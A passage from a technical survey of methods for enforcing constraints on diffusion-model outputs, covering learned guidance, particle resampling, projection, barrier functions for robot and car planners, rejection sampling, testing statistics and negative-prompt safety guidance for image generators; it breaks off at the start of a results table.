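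A financial stress test was harder. They trained a diffusion model on the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Tesla and JPMorgan over 64-day windows, then required Tesla to lose more than 5% over the last ten days. The table shows the five-day return of a portfolio holding equal amounts of the four stocks. The first row comes from unguided runs that happened to meet the condition.

| | Guidance scale | Mean return | Worst 5% of cases fall below |
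|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer for this model | none | −2.21% | −8.71% |
| Slope of learned h | 1 | −0.01% | −7.22% |
| Slope of learned h | 5 | −1.34% | −9.38% |
| Second network | 1 | −0.36% | −7.59% |
| Second network | 2 | −1.13% | −8.49% |

Exact guidance at a scale of 1 would reproduce the first row almost perfectly. At that scale, both learned versions missed most of the average loss, so the researchers had to raise the scale above 1 and choose its value by comparing the results with the correct answer. With the same scales, the learned versions predicted the 5% and 10% thresholds to within one percentage point on market data from after the training period, but again understated the average loss, at −1.12% and −0.88% against an actual −2.07%.

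Experiments on methods aimed at hard constraints provide little information about violations. Guo and colleagues give a figure for one example, in which waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and must exceed 1. About 9% of guided samples were below 1, compared with 63% without guidance. They present this as a deliberate softening that makes the samples more realistic. In a simulated hospital with frequent arrivals and long stays, queues grew more slowly under similarly softened guidance than under the exact conditional distribution. A planner testing the hospital against the stated conditions would therefore have underestimated the load.

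### The data's h and the model's h

Regression on noised data estimates the probability of success under the data distribution, while regression on model runs estimates it under the model's own denoising process. When the score is imperfect, these two probabilities can differ widely. For the molecular filter at pure noise, the first averages 35.3% and the second 54.3%.

The model's h is therefore the natural choice for preventing violations, because only it can condition the actual sampler exactly. The data's h is meant to reproduce the proportions in the data, but it does not exactly match the sampler's process.

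Jaiswal and Farooque measured the mismatch with a calibration test. A network is well calibrated if, among samples where it predicts a 30% chance of success, about 30% succeed. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates. They trained the network on noised data, then compared the error on noised test images with the error on 2,000 unguided model runs.

| Constraint | Denoising steps | Model's pass rate | Error on noised data | Error on model runs |
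|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pixels | 1,000 | 31.5% | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Red pixels | 100 | 46.0% | 0.049 | 0.155 |
| Bright top half | 1,000 | 21.8% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Bright top half | 100 | 21.8% | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Taking fewer, larger steps changed the model's output distribution, and the predictions got worse for the constraint whose pass rate had shifted. A calibration test on noised data alone would not have detected this.

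Despite the threefold error, 99.5% of samples satisfied the red-pixel constraint with 100 steps and a scale of 2. One reason may be that guidance depends only on the gradient of log h, which does not change when h is multiplied by a constant. Underestimating success by the same factor everywhere would therefore not affect the guidance, even though it shows up as an error in the test.

### One step of sequential Monte Carlo

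Learned guidance is still approximate, and SMC can be used to correct it. An early SMC method for diffusion models is the Twisted Diffusion Sampler (Wu, Trippe et al., 2023). *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) builds on it and related work.

SMC runs M samples at once, called particles, and each starts with a weight of 1. The user supplies a guided denoising step and an estimate ĥ_t of the h-function. Write p(x_{t−1} | x_t) for the probability density of a move under the unguided model and m(x_{t−1} | x_t) for its density under the guided one. Each step then has three parts:

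1. **Proposal.** Every particle takes one guided denoising step.
2. **Weighting.** The sampler multiplies each particle's weight by p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t) and by ĥ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) / ĥ_t(x_t).
3. **Resampling.** If the weights have become too unequal, the sampler draws M new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights and resets all weights to 1. Heavy particles are likely to leave several copies, and light ones tend to disappear.

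The first ratio corrects for the guidance. If the guided sampler makes a move twice as often as the unguided model would, this ratio halves the weight of each particle that makes that move. The second ratio increases the weight of particles whose estimated chance of success has risen. When the guidance and h are both exact, the two ratios cancel, because the h-transform multiplies the probability of each move by h(x_{t−1})/h(x_t). All weights then stay at 1, so no SMC correction is needed.

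To decide when to resample, the sampler computes the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is M when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the two-value example, two particles moving without guidance might reach x = +0.71 and x = −0.71 at ᾱ = 0.5. The value of h rises from about 0.5 to 0.88 for the first particle and falls from about 0.5 to 0.12 for the second, so their weights are 1.76 and 0.24 and the effective sample size is 1.27.

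### Why exactness needs unlimited particles

In a run without resampling, the intermediate estimates cancel. A particle's weight includes the ratios ĥ_{T−1}/ĥ_T, ĥ_{T−2}/ĥ_{T−1} and so on, whose product is ĥ_0 at the finished sample divided by ĥ_T at the start. If ĥ_T is constant, the target depends only on ĥ_0. Resampling does not change the target, because the expected number of copies of each particle is proportional to its weight.

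This holds for averages over a very large set of particles. With M = 1, the single particle always survives, whatever its weight, so the output is the same as with ordinary guidance. With a few dozen particles, weighting can only favor some of the outputs that these particles happen to reach over others. As M grows, the weighted set approaches the target distribution and the bias disappears.

Poor intermediate estimates can make the necessary M enormous. Suppose SMC uses the DPS weight exp(−L) at the posterior mean as ĥ in the two-value example, with λ = 100 and ᾱ = 0.01. The weight at x = +1 is then about 550 million times the weight at x = −1. The correct ratio is 1.2, because even a particle at −1 has a 45% chance of finishing at +1. Resampling with these weights would almost certainly discard the particle at −1, along with nearly every other particle except those farthest to the right.

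The loss does not matter much in that example, where only one output is acceptable. It would matter in Burns and Fridovich-Keil's problem with the measurement x² ≈ 6.25, where 2.5 is the only clean value that fits. The DPS weight there is higher for particles whose posterior mean is near −2.5, so early resampling would keep the particles moving toward negative values and discard those moving toward 2.5. The mistake could show up in later weights, but resampling could not recover the discarded particles.

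A common precaution is to introduce the weights gradually. Takagi and Sugiyama raise ĥ to a power that starts at zero and grows during the run. In the two-value case, using 1% of the penalty's full strength at ᾱ = 0.01 would reduce the ratio from 550 million to 1.2, the correct value.

### PU Steering

Takagi and Sugiyama use SMC for negative guidance, which steers samples away from an unwanted condition c, such as an artistic style. Their method, PU Steering, has the target density

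p(x) · (1 − Pr(c | x))^λ, up to a constant factor

where p is the model's output distribution. At λ = 0 this is the unguided model, at λ = 1 it is the model's distribution given that c is absent, and larger values avoid c more strongly.

The weights require a classifier for c. The user has examples of c, or a score for it, but no examples labelled as free of it. Positive–unlabelled (PU) learning fills the gap. Unlabelled samples from the model are a mixture, in which a share π has the condition. The classifier's loss on the missing negative examples is therefore

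(1 − π) · (loss on negatives) = (loss on unlabelled samples) − π · (loss on positives treated as negatives)

where each loss is an average and the user has to know or estimate π.

The running particles serve as the unlabelled samples. Guidance has moved them, so they no longer represent the unguided model. To correct for this shift, each particle carries a second weight that contains only the ratio p/m. At every denoising step, the method moves the particles, briefly retrains the classifier on the new positions, updates the main weights and resamples if necessary.

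The classifier takes the posterior mean as its input, which reintroduces the approximation used in DPS. The approximation's errors matter less here because the posterior mean of a finished sample is the sample itself. Takagi and Sugiyama conclude that, because the ratios cancel, only the final classifier determines the target, so the earlier ones need not be accurate. This is correct with unlimited particles, but with a limited number, a bad early classifier can still remove good particles. They acknowledge that its errors affect the variance of the weights.

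Their convergence proof also covers a somewhat different algorithm, which trains the classifier on a separate set of particles. The proof assumes that Pr(c | x) stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't cover hard constraints, for which this probability is exactly 0 or 1 on finished samples. In the experiments, they also count all final particles equally instead of using the particles' last weights.

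### What PU Steering achieved

The clearest test used three-dimensional data with 12 clusters, three of which the sampler had to avoid. Takagi and Sugiyama ran 1,024 particles for 100 steps and repeated the experiment 50 times. They compared their method with a sign-flipped version of classifier-free guidance and with Dynamic Negative Guidance, which adjusts the guidance strength for each sample based on an estimate of Pr(c | x_t).

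| Method | Mean probability of avoided condition | Wasserstein distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Sign-flipped guidance, strength 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Exact conditional score | 0.012 | 1.5 |

The older methods could either avoid the condition or preserve the distribution, but not both. Sign-flipped guidance pushed its samples into a few of the nine permitted clusters, while PU Steering kept samples in all nine.

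The CIFAR-10 experiments tested avoiding either aircraft or all four vehicle classes, with 128 particles and 200 reference images per avoided class. PU Steering used proposals from the Safe Denoiser, an existing method. At the same proposal strength, adding the classifier and resampling gave better combinations of avoidance, image quality and balance among the remaining classes. Because there were so few particles, Takagi and Sugiyama replaced the PU loss with an ordinary classification loss that treats the particles as negatives. The image results therefore support the general approach more than the exact algorithm in the theorem.

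They then tried Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt for a café terrace under a starry sky, which often produces a Van Gogh imitation. They wanted to keep the scene but remove the style. For comparison, they generated 8,192 images without avoidance and kept the quarter that a separate detector rated least like Van Gogh. A second set filtered the same way had a mean style probability of 0.238. PU Steering with 128 particles reached 0.235, and its FID of 28.1 was the best of the methods tested.

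Halving the number of particles to 64 raised the style probability to 0.276 and the FID to 33.5. More particles should improve the results further, but each one has to go through the network at every step. Takagi and Sugiyama also warn that with frequent resampling, a few early particles may become the ancestors of the entire final set, which would leave far fewer independent images than particles.

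## Projection, barrier functions and checks on finished outputs

Learned guidance and weighted particles reduce constraint violations, but neither rules them out. A sampler can rule them out, even with inaccurate early estimates, if its last operation moves the sample into the constraint set C or discards any sample outside it. Early errors can still make outputs less realistic or slower to produce.

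### Projection during sampling

Projection replaces a point with the nearest point in the constraint set C. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) projects the noisy sample after every denoising step, which guarantees that the final sample satisfies the constraint if C is convex, regardless of the score. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. For a daily electricity demand curve, "demand peaks at 6 p.m." is a convex constraint because the average of two curves that peak at 6 also peaks at 6. The constraint "demand peaks at 6 or 8 p.m." isn't convex, since averaging a curve that peaks at 6 with one that peaks at 8 can produce a curve that peaks at 7.

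Projecting the noisy sample disturbs the denoising process. Suppose the constraint in the two-value example is x_0 = +1. At ᾱ = 0.01, noisy versions of +1 are spread around 0.1 with a standard deviation of almost 1, but projection would put every sample at exactly 1. The projected samples no longer have the distribution that the score describes.

Narasimhan, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Posterior Sampling*, correct the posterior mean instead. Each step of their method, which generates time series, has three parts:

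1. Compute the posterior mean m with Tweedie's formula.
2. Find the point z that minimises ½‖z − m‖² + γ_t · V(z), where V is a penalty for violating the constraints and is zero inside C.
3. Treat z as the predicted clean sample and add back the right amount of noise for the next step.

The weight γ_t is small early in the run, when the posterior mean is unreliable, and grows without limit toward the end. For the constraint z ≤ 1 with m = 3 and a penalty of (z − 1)²/2 above 1, the solution is z = (3 + γ)/(1 + γ), which is 2.82 at γ = 0.1, 1.18 at γ = 10 and 1.002 at γ = 1,000. The sampler adds no noise after the last correction, so the output is the corrected point.

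Narasimhan and colleagues tested the method on stock prices, traffic and air quality, with up to about 100 constraints at once. None of its outputs violated a constraint by more than the tolerance of 0.01, while gradient guidance had violation rates between 89% and 100%. A high violation rate does not require large errors when there are so many constraints, because a sampler that met each of 100 independent constraints 98% of the time would meet all of them only 13% of the time. The paper also reports about 10% better sample quality and 42% greater similarity to real series than earlier methods. All the tested constraints were convex, as the paper's guarantee requires.

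### When a last projection is enough

A final projection onto C guarantees the constraint if the solver finds a point in C and nothing changes the output afterwards. When C is convex, the nearest point is unique and standard solvers find it reliably, but when C is non-convex, a solver can stop at a point outside C that no small change improves.

Proteins are hard to constrain because the constraints cover bond lengths and angles as well as contacts between distant parts of the chain. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (Christopher, Seamann and colleagues, 2025) compares projecting the noisy structure at every step with correcting the predicted clean structure. Projecting the noisy structure either failed to converge with all constraints active, or satisfied the constraints every time but produced no realistic proteins. Correcting the predicted clean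 structure satisfied the constraints 100% of the time, and 97.8% of the proteins were realistic.

The sampler predicts the clean structure, moves it toward C, then adds fresh noise. Forming a bond between distant parts can distort the geometry nearby, so the correction uses two copies of the structure, one for local geometry and one for distant contacts, and gradually brings them together. The theory guarantees a unique correction only when the predicted structure is already close to C, which is more likely late in the run.

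The fresh noise also lets a late correction change the kind of output, which DPS can hardly do. Suppose the constraint in the two-value example is x_0 ≥ 0.5, and a sample at ᾱ = 0.9 is heading towards −1. Its posterior mean is almost exactly −1, and projection moves that to 0.5. Adding fresh noise at the same level gives a new sample centred at 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.32. This sample is positive 93% of the time, in which case it will probably finish at +1.

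Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion denoise a compressed representation, which a decoder network turns into an image, but the constraint usually applies to the image. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore decodes the sample, measures the violation and adjusts the compressed representation until the image meets the constraint. The paper notes that this is not a true projection, because the nearest acceptable image may not come from the nearest acceptable representation. Even a convex constraint on pixels can correspond to a non-convex set of representations, so the guarantee for convex constraints no longer applies. Projecting the decoded image itself would restore the guarantee for a convex constraint on pixels, but the model could no longer repair any resulting damage to the image.

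Later operations can undo a projection. If a sample lies on a flat boundary of C, even tiny added noise moves it outside half the time. If it lay on 20 such boundaries at right angles, it would stay inside about once in a million times. Rounding, compression or resizing can also move a sample outside C. The last projection must therefore come after all of these operations, or leave a margin large enough to keep the sample inside C despite them.

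Samples can satisfy the constraint and still follow the wrong distribution. If the data are standard normal and the constraint is x_0 ≥ 1, projecting only the finished samples would put 84% of them at exactly 1. The correct distribution has no such concentration at 1, and its mean is 1.53. According to Christopher and colleagues, projection during sampling is also biased, because samples tend to gather near the boundary.

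Projection can also hide the fact that early guidance pushed a sample in the wrong direction. In Burns and Fridovich-Keil's problem with the measurement x² ≈ 6.25, DPS mostly produced values that contradicted the measurement, such as −4 and −1.2. Projection would move both to −2.5, whose square is exactly 6.25. A verifier that checked only the square would accept this value, even though it is not in the data.

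### Constraints on averages

Projection applies to each sample separately, whereas primal–dual methods usually control an average over many samples. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) requires E[f(x)] ≤ 0, which allows some samples to have f above zero if others compensate. One application is a wireless network in which 200 users interfere with each other. There may be no single setting of the transmitters' power that serves everyone, but alternating between settings can give each user an adequate average rate.

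The method attaches a price λ to each constraint. For fixed prices, the target density is proportional to exp(−(f_0(x) + λ · f(x))/β), where f_0 is the cost to minimise and β controls how varied the samples are. After each denoising step, the sampler updates the prices:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · average of f(posterior mean))

The average is over a batch of samples that share the same penalty weights. If the batch violates a constraint on average, that constraint's weight increases, and the following steps penalise violations of it more heavily.

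These updates use the posterior mean, so the early ones can be badly wrong. Hadou and colleagues prove that the effect of such errors fades over later updates. In their bound, a squared error made k steps before the final update has a weight proportional to r^k, for some r below 1. With r = 0.95, an error made 100 steps before the final update has 0.6% of the weight of one made at the final update. Errors in the late updates still matter, so the theory guarantees only that even the average constraint holds approximately.

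In the wireless test, 95.5% of users reached their minimum rate with the primal–dual sampler, compared with 85.6% without constraints, 90.8% with DPS and 91.9% with projection at every step. A model trained on expert solutions reached 99.3%, but its average rate was lower. The primal–dual sampler needs its own network, trained for a range of dual-variable values, so it cannot be added to an arbitrary pretrained model.

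An average constraint can limit the violation rate if f equals 1 − r for a violating sample and −r for any other, where r is the permitted rate. With r = 1%, the constraint holds exactly when at most 1% of samples are violating. This is still too weak for a hard constraint, because it doesn't guarantee that any individual sample complies.

### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions come from robotics, where they prevent a moving system from leaving a safe region. Let b(x) be a smooth function that is at least zero exactly when x is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. If the system moves with velocity u, the barrier condition is

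∇b(x) · u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the safe region, b may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. Outside, α(b) is negative, so b has to rise.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this condition to the denoising process of a model that plans paths for robots. They treat each denoising step as a movement with velocity u_0 and look for the closest velocity that satisfies the condition. For a single constraint, the answer is

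u = u_0 + ∇b · max(0, −∇b · u_0 − α(b)) / ‖∇b‖²

so a step that already satisfies the condition stays as it is. With several constraints, the sampler solves a small optimisation problem at each step.

In ordinary robotics, the system starts in a safe state and only has to stay there. A diffusion planner starts from random noise, so its first path almost always has some points inside an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues therefore define finite-time diffusion invariance, which requires the path to become safe at some denoising step and remain safe until the end.

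Their basic proof does not fully establish this. If α(b) = εb and the path starts outside the safe region, the condition guarantees only that the violation shrinks exponentially toward zero, not that it reaches zero. The proof relies on the random noise in denoising to carry the path across the boundary. If each step has a probability p of crossing, the chance of success within j steps is 1 − (1 − p)^j, which is why the theorem guarantees safety "with almost probability 1". With p = 5% and 50 steps, that chance would be 92%.

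Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, close this gap with a different α. Their planner uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves noise to data along a deterministic path. If s is the amount by which b falls short of a safety margin δ, their condition makes s shrink at a rate of at least ε · s^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. This rate falls more slowly than s itself, so s reaches zero after a time of at most

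s^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ))

For s = 1, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 10, the limit is 0.2 in a correction phase that lasts from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes continuous movement, but a real sampler takes finite steps. Suppose the safe region is a disc of radius 1 and a point on its edge moves 0.1 along the tangent. The barrier condition holds at the start of the step, but the point ends just outside the disc, 1.005 from the centre. The margin δ can absorb such errors if the steps are small enough. Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) state in *MA-SafeDiffuser* that sufficiently small steps keep a safe path safe even without a margin. But their inequality for one step contains an error term proportional to the square of the step size, so it does not guarantee that a point exactly on the boundary stays in the safe region.

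The theorem also assumes either that the optimisation problem always has a solution or that the sampler can relax the constraints early and remove the relaxation by the end. This is harder to satisfy when planning for several robots at once, as Ravish and colleagues do, because every pair of robots adds a constraint. Ten robots have 45 constraints for collisions among themselves, besides those for walls, and the problem may then have no solution.

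Barrier methods also need the gradient of b, and the robot's equations of motion if the condition applies to the motion itself. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) addresses systems available only as a simulator without gradients. Its method stops denoising at about the time different kinds of plan have separated, then searches for a good plan by trial and error, with a penalty for barrier violations.

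### Results and local traps

The table shows Xiao and colleagues' results for paths through a maze with two added obstacles. The obstacle columns give b, which is −1 at the centre of an obstacle and should be at least 0.

| Method | Oval obstacle | Box-like obstacle | Planning score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified planner | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.02 | 0.007 |
| Simple truncation | −0.0000001 | −0.759 | 0.75 | 0.024 |
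| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| SafeDiffuser | −0.0000002 | −0.0000005 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.107 |

SafeDiffuser removed the violations almost completely, and Xiao and colleagues suggest computational error as one cause of what little remained. Each step took about 15 times as long as in the unmodified planner. The planning scores vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8 for most methods, so small differences in score mean little. For a robot arm, the constraints raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, possibly because they prevented collisions between its joints.

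A path can satisfy every barrier constraint and still have a gap that a robot cannot cross. Early in denoising, noise scatters the points of a path on all sides of an obstacle. Once a point is in the safe region, the basic version of SafeDiffuser does not let it cross the obstacle again, so it may get stuck at the boundary while its neighbours settle on the other side. Yang, Jang and Han call this a local trap and detect it by checking for a large gap between consecutive points.

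Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies. The first allows violations early on, gradually stops allowing them, and adds 50 steps at the end to complete the correction. The second replaces b(x) ≥ 0 with b(x) ≥ γ, where γ starts low enough for the initial noise to satisfy the condition, then rises to 0 by the last step. The second has a stronger proof because it doesn't depend on a chance jump into the safe region. The path starts inside the loosened region and only has to stay inside as the region tightens.

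SafeFlowMatcher avoids most of the problem by first generating a complete path without constraints, often in a single step, and then correcting that path under the barrier condition. Yang, Jang and Han argue that the intermediate paths do not need to be safe because a robot never carries them out.

### From a safe path to a safe drive

Even a check on the finished path may not ensure that a car drives safely. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, object that SafeDiffuser enforces safety across denoising steps rather than over the time the car is driving. A path made up of safe positions may require a turn that the car cannot make. The controller then follows a different path, which the guarantee does not cover.

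PC-Diffuser therefore simulates the car's motion inside the denoising loop. At each step it takes the predicted clean path, calculates how a car with realistic steering would follow it, and reduces the speed wherever the barrier condition requires it. It leaves the steering unchanged so that the car stays on the planned route. The corrected trajectory replaces the predicted path, and the sampler adds noise and continues.

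Ku and Lyu tested the method in the driving simulator nuPlan, on 68 scenes in which the original planner always collided.

| Method | Collision rate | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Classifier guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three versions | 78.6% to 88.6% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| PC-Diffuser's correction, last step only | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser's correction, every step | 10.3% | 0.59 |

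The percentages for classifier guidance and SafeDiffuser correspond to whole numbers of collisions in 70 scenes rather than 68, so the sets of scenes may differ slightly, but this could not explain so large a gap. Most of the improvement comes from checking the actual drive, since a single correction at the end lowers the collision rate to 16.9%. Correcting at every step prevented only four or five more collisions, and it took five times as long as the original planner, while a single correction took 1.5 times as long.

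PC-Diffuser still collided in seven scenes despite its proof of safety. Ku and Lyu attribute these collisions to simulated cars that unnaturally swarm the planner's car from all sides. Their proof shows that stopping always satisfies the barrier condition, but it accounts only for the movement of the planner's car, so it doesn't rule out another car hitting the planner's car after it stops.

Because a robot's motion can differ from its plan, Ravish and colleagues add a second safety filter that adjusts each movement just before the robot carries it out. They call this filter essential to the guarantee. If it works, the robot's safety depends on the filter and its model of the surroundings, and the diffusion model only has to generate useful movements.

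### Draw, verify, discard

Rejection sampling gives the simplest guarantee. It works with non-convex sets, constraints checked by a yes/no program, and any decoder, because it doesn't need to compute a gradient or find the nearest valid point. Its main weakness is that it can require many draws.

Only 1% of the training images meet Jaiswal and Farooque's strict version of the red-pixel constraint. Its base rate is 1.7%, so each accepted image takes about 59 draws without guidance. With guidance from a learned h-function, 95.5% to 99.0% of images passed, and the computing time per satisfying image fell by a factor of 53 to 55. The base rate comes from only 2,000 images, and its uncertainty widens the range for that factor to between 38 and 77. For two constraints with base rates of 30.8% and 22.5%, guidance reduced computing time by factors of only 3.0 and 4.2.

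Some guided images still failed, but a sampler can check each image and redraw those that fail. At a satisfaction rate of 95.5%, it needs on average 1/0.955 ≈ 1.05 draws per accepted image, and every accepted image satisfies the constraint as long as the verifier is correct. Even mediocre guidance helps. Jaiswal and Farooque's nearly grey images from Stable Diffusion passed only 60.0% of the time, but that reduces the average number of draws from 14 to 1.7.

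Guidance also helps when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts every good image and 1% of the bad ones. The table compares the two samplers for the strict red-pixel constraint.

| | Unguided (1.7% good) | Guided (95.5% good) |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per good image | 59 | 1.05 |
| Chance that three draws are all bad | 95% | 0.009% |
| Bad images among those accepted | 37% | 0.05% |

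Without guidance, so many images are bad that the verifier's rare mistakes make up over a third of what it accepts. The calculation assumes that the verifier makes mistakes as often on guided images as on unguided ones. But guidance trained on the verifier's labels may steer toward images that the verifier wrongly accepts, which would raise the 1%.

Checking guided samples and discarding failures keeps the guided sampler's proportions among acceptable outputs, whereas plain rejection sampling keeps the original model's. If guidance has nearly eliminated one kind of acceptable output, as DPS did in Porteous and colleagues' two-cluster experiment, the check will not restore it. Jaiswal and Farooque saw no sign of lower quality for the two common constraints at a guidance scale of 2. The guided images had FIDs of 48.8 and 39.2, compared with 48.4 and 42.4 for rejection sampling.

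The sampler also needs a rule for when no draw passes. Even with an average satisfaction rate of 95.5%, almost every draw could fail for a few prompts or traffic scenes. If every draw fails, the sampler can keep the guarantee only by returning nothing or switching to a fallback known to be safe. Returning nothing is an option for an image generator but not for a moving car, and Ku and Lyu warn that emergency braking, a common fallback, can be dangerous in dense traffic.

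### What a test can establish

If a system has no final check, or its verifier may be wrong, the remaining evidence comes from testing. Suppose each output fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

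The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In Jaiswal and Farooque's two-dimensional example with exact guidance, all 2,000 samples met the constraint, so by itself the test only shows that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

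The formula requires independent trials, and large tests often have fewer independent trials than samples. Suppose 1% of all prompts always lead to failures, and a tester generates 1,000 images for each of 100 prompts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts is among the failing ones, and the tester would then see 100,000 successes in a row. For failures that depend on the prompt, n is 100, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. Particles from a single sequential Monte Carlo run are not independent either.

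The result also holds only for the system and the inputs that the test covered. Taking fewer denoising steps raised the base rate for red pixels in Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments, so even a change made for speed requires a new test. The test needs a different verifier from the one in the sampler, because a sampler that discards everything its verifier rejects will always score 100% with that verifier, whatever mistakes the verifier makes.

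Random testing is weakest against people who look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in 100,000 defeats a system, a test with 10,000 random prompts will miss the problem 90% of the time. An attacker needs only one such prompt and can reuse it as often as they like.

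## Safety guidance in image and text generators

Operators of image generators have to expect that some users will deliberately try to produce forbidden images. Retraining a model to forget a subject takes labelled data and computing time, and it can damage the model's other abilities. Many researchers therefore steer images away from nudity, violence or a particular artist's style during sampling. The correct strength of this steering depends on how likely the unwanted content is to appear, which is hard to estimate from the noisy sample early in a run.

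### The exact form of negative guidance

Let p be the probability, given the current noisy sample x, that the finished sample will contain an unwanted concept c. In negative guidance the constraint is the absence of c, so its h-function is 1 − p, and exact guidance is

∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p) = −p/(1 − p) · ∇ log p

By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p is the difference between the score with the concept and the score without it:

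exact negative guidance = −p/(1 − p) · (∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x))

The bracket points toward the concept, and the minus sign reverses that direction. The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds that the concept will appear. If the user has typed a prompt, every term also depends on it, so the bracket compares "prompt plus concept" with "prompt alone".

In practice, safety guidance usually takes the form of a negative prompt, which lists things to leave out. Negative prompts exist because image models handle negation badly. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) notes that a request for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces one who is. The sampler also runs the network on the negative prompt and subtracts the resulting prediction, multiplied by a fixed weight.

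No fixed weight suits every prompt. At the first denoising step, p is the prompt's base rate for the concept. If a harmless prompt produces nudity 1% of the time, the correct weight at that step is 0.01. If another prompt produces it 96% of the time, the correct weight is 24, about 2,400 times as large.

The odds also change greatly during a run. In the two-value example, suppose −1 is the unwanted value and x = −√ᾱ, the centre of its noisy versions.

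| Signal fraction ᾱ | p | Odds p/(1 − p) | Size of the score difference | Exact push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 0.34 | 2.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999998 | 66 million | 0.0000003 | 19.0 |

The product of the odds and the score difference stays moderate because the score difference shrinks as the odds grow. A neural network cannot reproduce this cancellation. At ᾱ = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in the score difference would change the push by 66,000. When p is small, an estimate of p that is ten times too low makes the push ten times too weak, and the sample may settle on the unwanted content before the estimate recovers.

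### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), one of the methods that PU Steering competed against, estimates the odds directly. It starts from an assumed base rate for c. After each denoising step, it checks whether the new sample lies closer to the network's prediction with the concept, μ_c, or to the prediction without it, μ:

log p_new = log p_old + (‖x_new − μ‖² − ‖x_new − μ_c‖²) / (2σ²)

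where σ² is the variance of the fresh noise. The method needs no classifier and updates its weight at every step.

Because the updates add up, an error in the starting value remains in every later estimate. Suppose p has risen to 0.9, so the correct weight is 9. If the assumed base rate was ten times too low, the estimate is 0.09 and the weight is 0.10. If the base rate was 10% too high, the estimate is 0.99 and the weight is 99. A slightly larger error would bring the estimate to 1, where the weight is infinite. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Removal Guidance* that practical versions cap the estimate for this reason. Takagi and Sugiyama add that the update treats each transition as Gaussian, which introduces a bias with no known bound.

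DNG suits models with a fixed set of labels, such as the ImageNet classes. Choi and colleagues argue that with free text, "not c" is not a single alternative that the network could have learned. They find that the estimated probability then often stays at middling values, too low to produce useful guidance.

### Safe Latent Diffusion and SP-Guard

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, is an early safety method that many later ones build on. It keeps a list of unsafe concepts and, at each step, runs the network three times: on the user's prompt, on the list, and on no text at all. It doesn't estimate p. Its weight for each element of the compressed image comes from the gap between the first two predictions,

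weight = min(1, s · |ε_prompt − ε_unsafe|) where ε_prompt − ε_unsafe is below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere

and the sampler subtracts this weight times (ε_unsafe − ε_no text). SLD also has warm-up steps, an initial stretch of the run in which the safety term stays off.

In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) identify two faults in this rule. The weight is capped at 1, so it cannot keep growing with the odds for highly unsafe prompts. The weight also increases with the gap between the two predictions, although a large gap suggests that the image is moving away from the unsafe concepts. The direction is also inexact because it compares the unsafe list with no text instead of adding the list to the prompt.

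Yu and Moon's method, SP-Guard, first estimates how dangerous the prompt is. For the first 10 of 50 steps, it applies no safety guidance and measures the cosine similarity between the change in the prediction due to the prompt and the change due to each unsafe concept. The average similarity for the closest concept is the risk score. From step 11 on, the guidance strength is proportional to this score, with a multiplier of 4 that later drops to 1. A mask restricts guidance to the tenth of the image's elements where the unsafe concept changes the prediction most.

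It is hard to predict from ten noisy steps how an individual image will turn out, but the prompt already determines the base rate of unsafe images. SP-Guard's score is a rough estimate of that rate, but it isn't calibrated as a probability and stays fixed for the rest of the run.

Yu and Moon tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe rates in the table are averages over four safety classifiers. I2P is a benchmark of prompts for unsafe content, and Ring-A-Bell is a collection of adversarial prompts designed to defeat safety measures. The fourth column gives the perceptual distance between each I2P image and the one the unguided model would have made. The FID is for images generated from harmless prompts.

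| Method | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell | Change to image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
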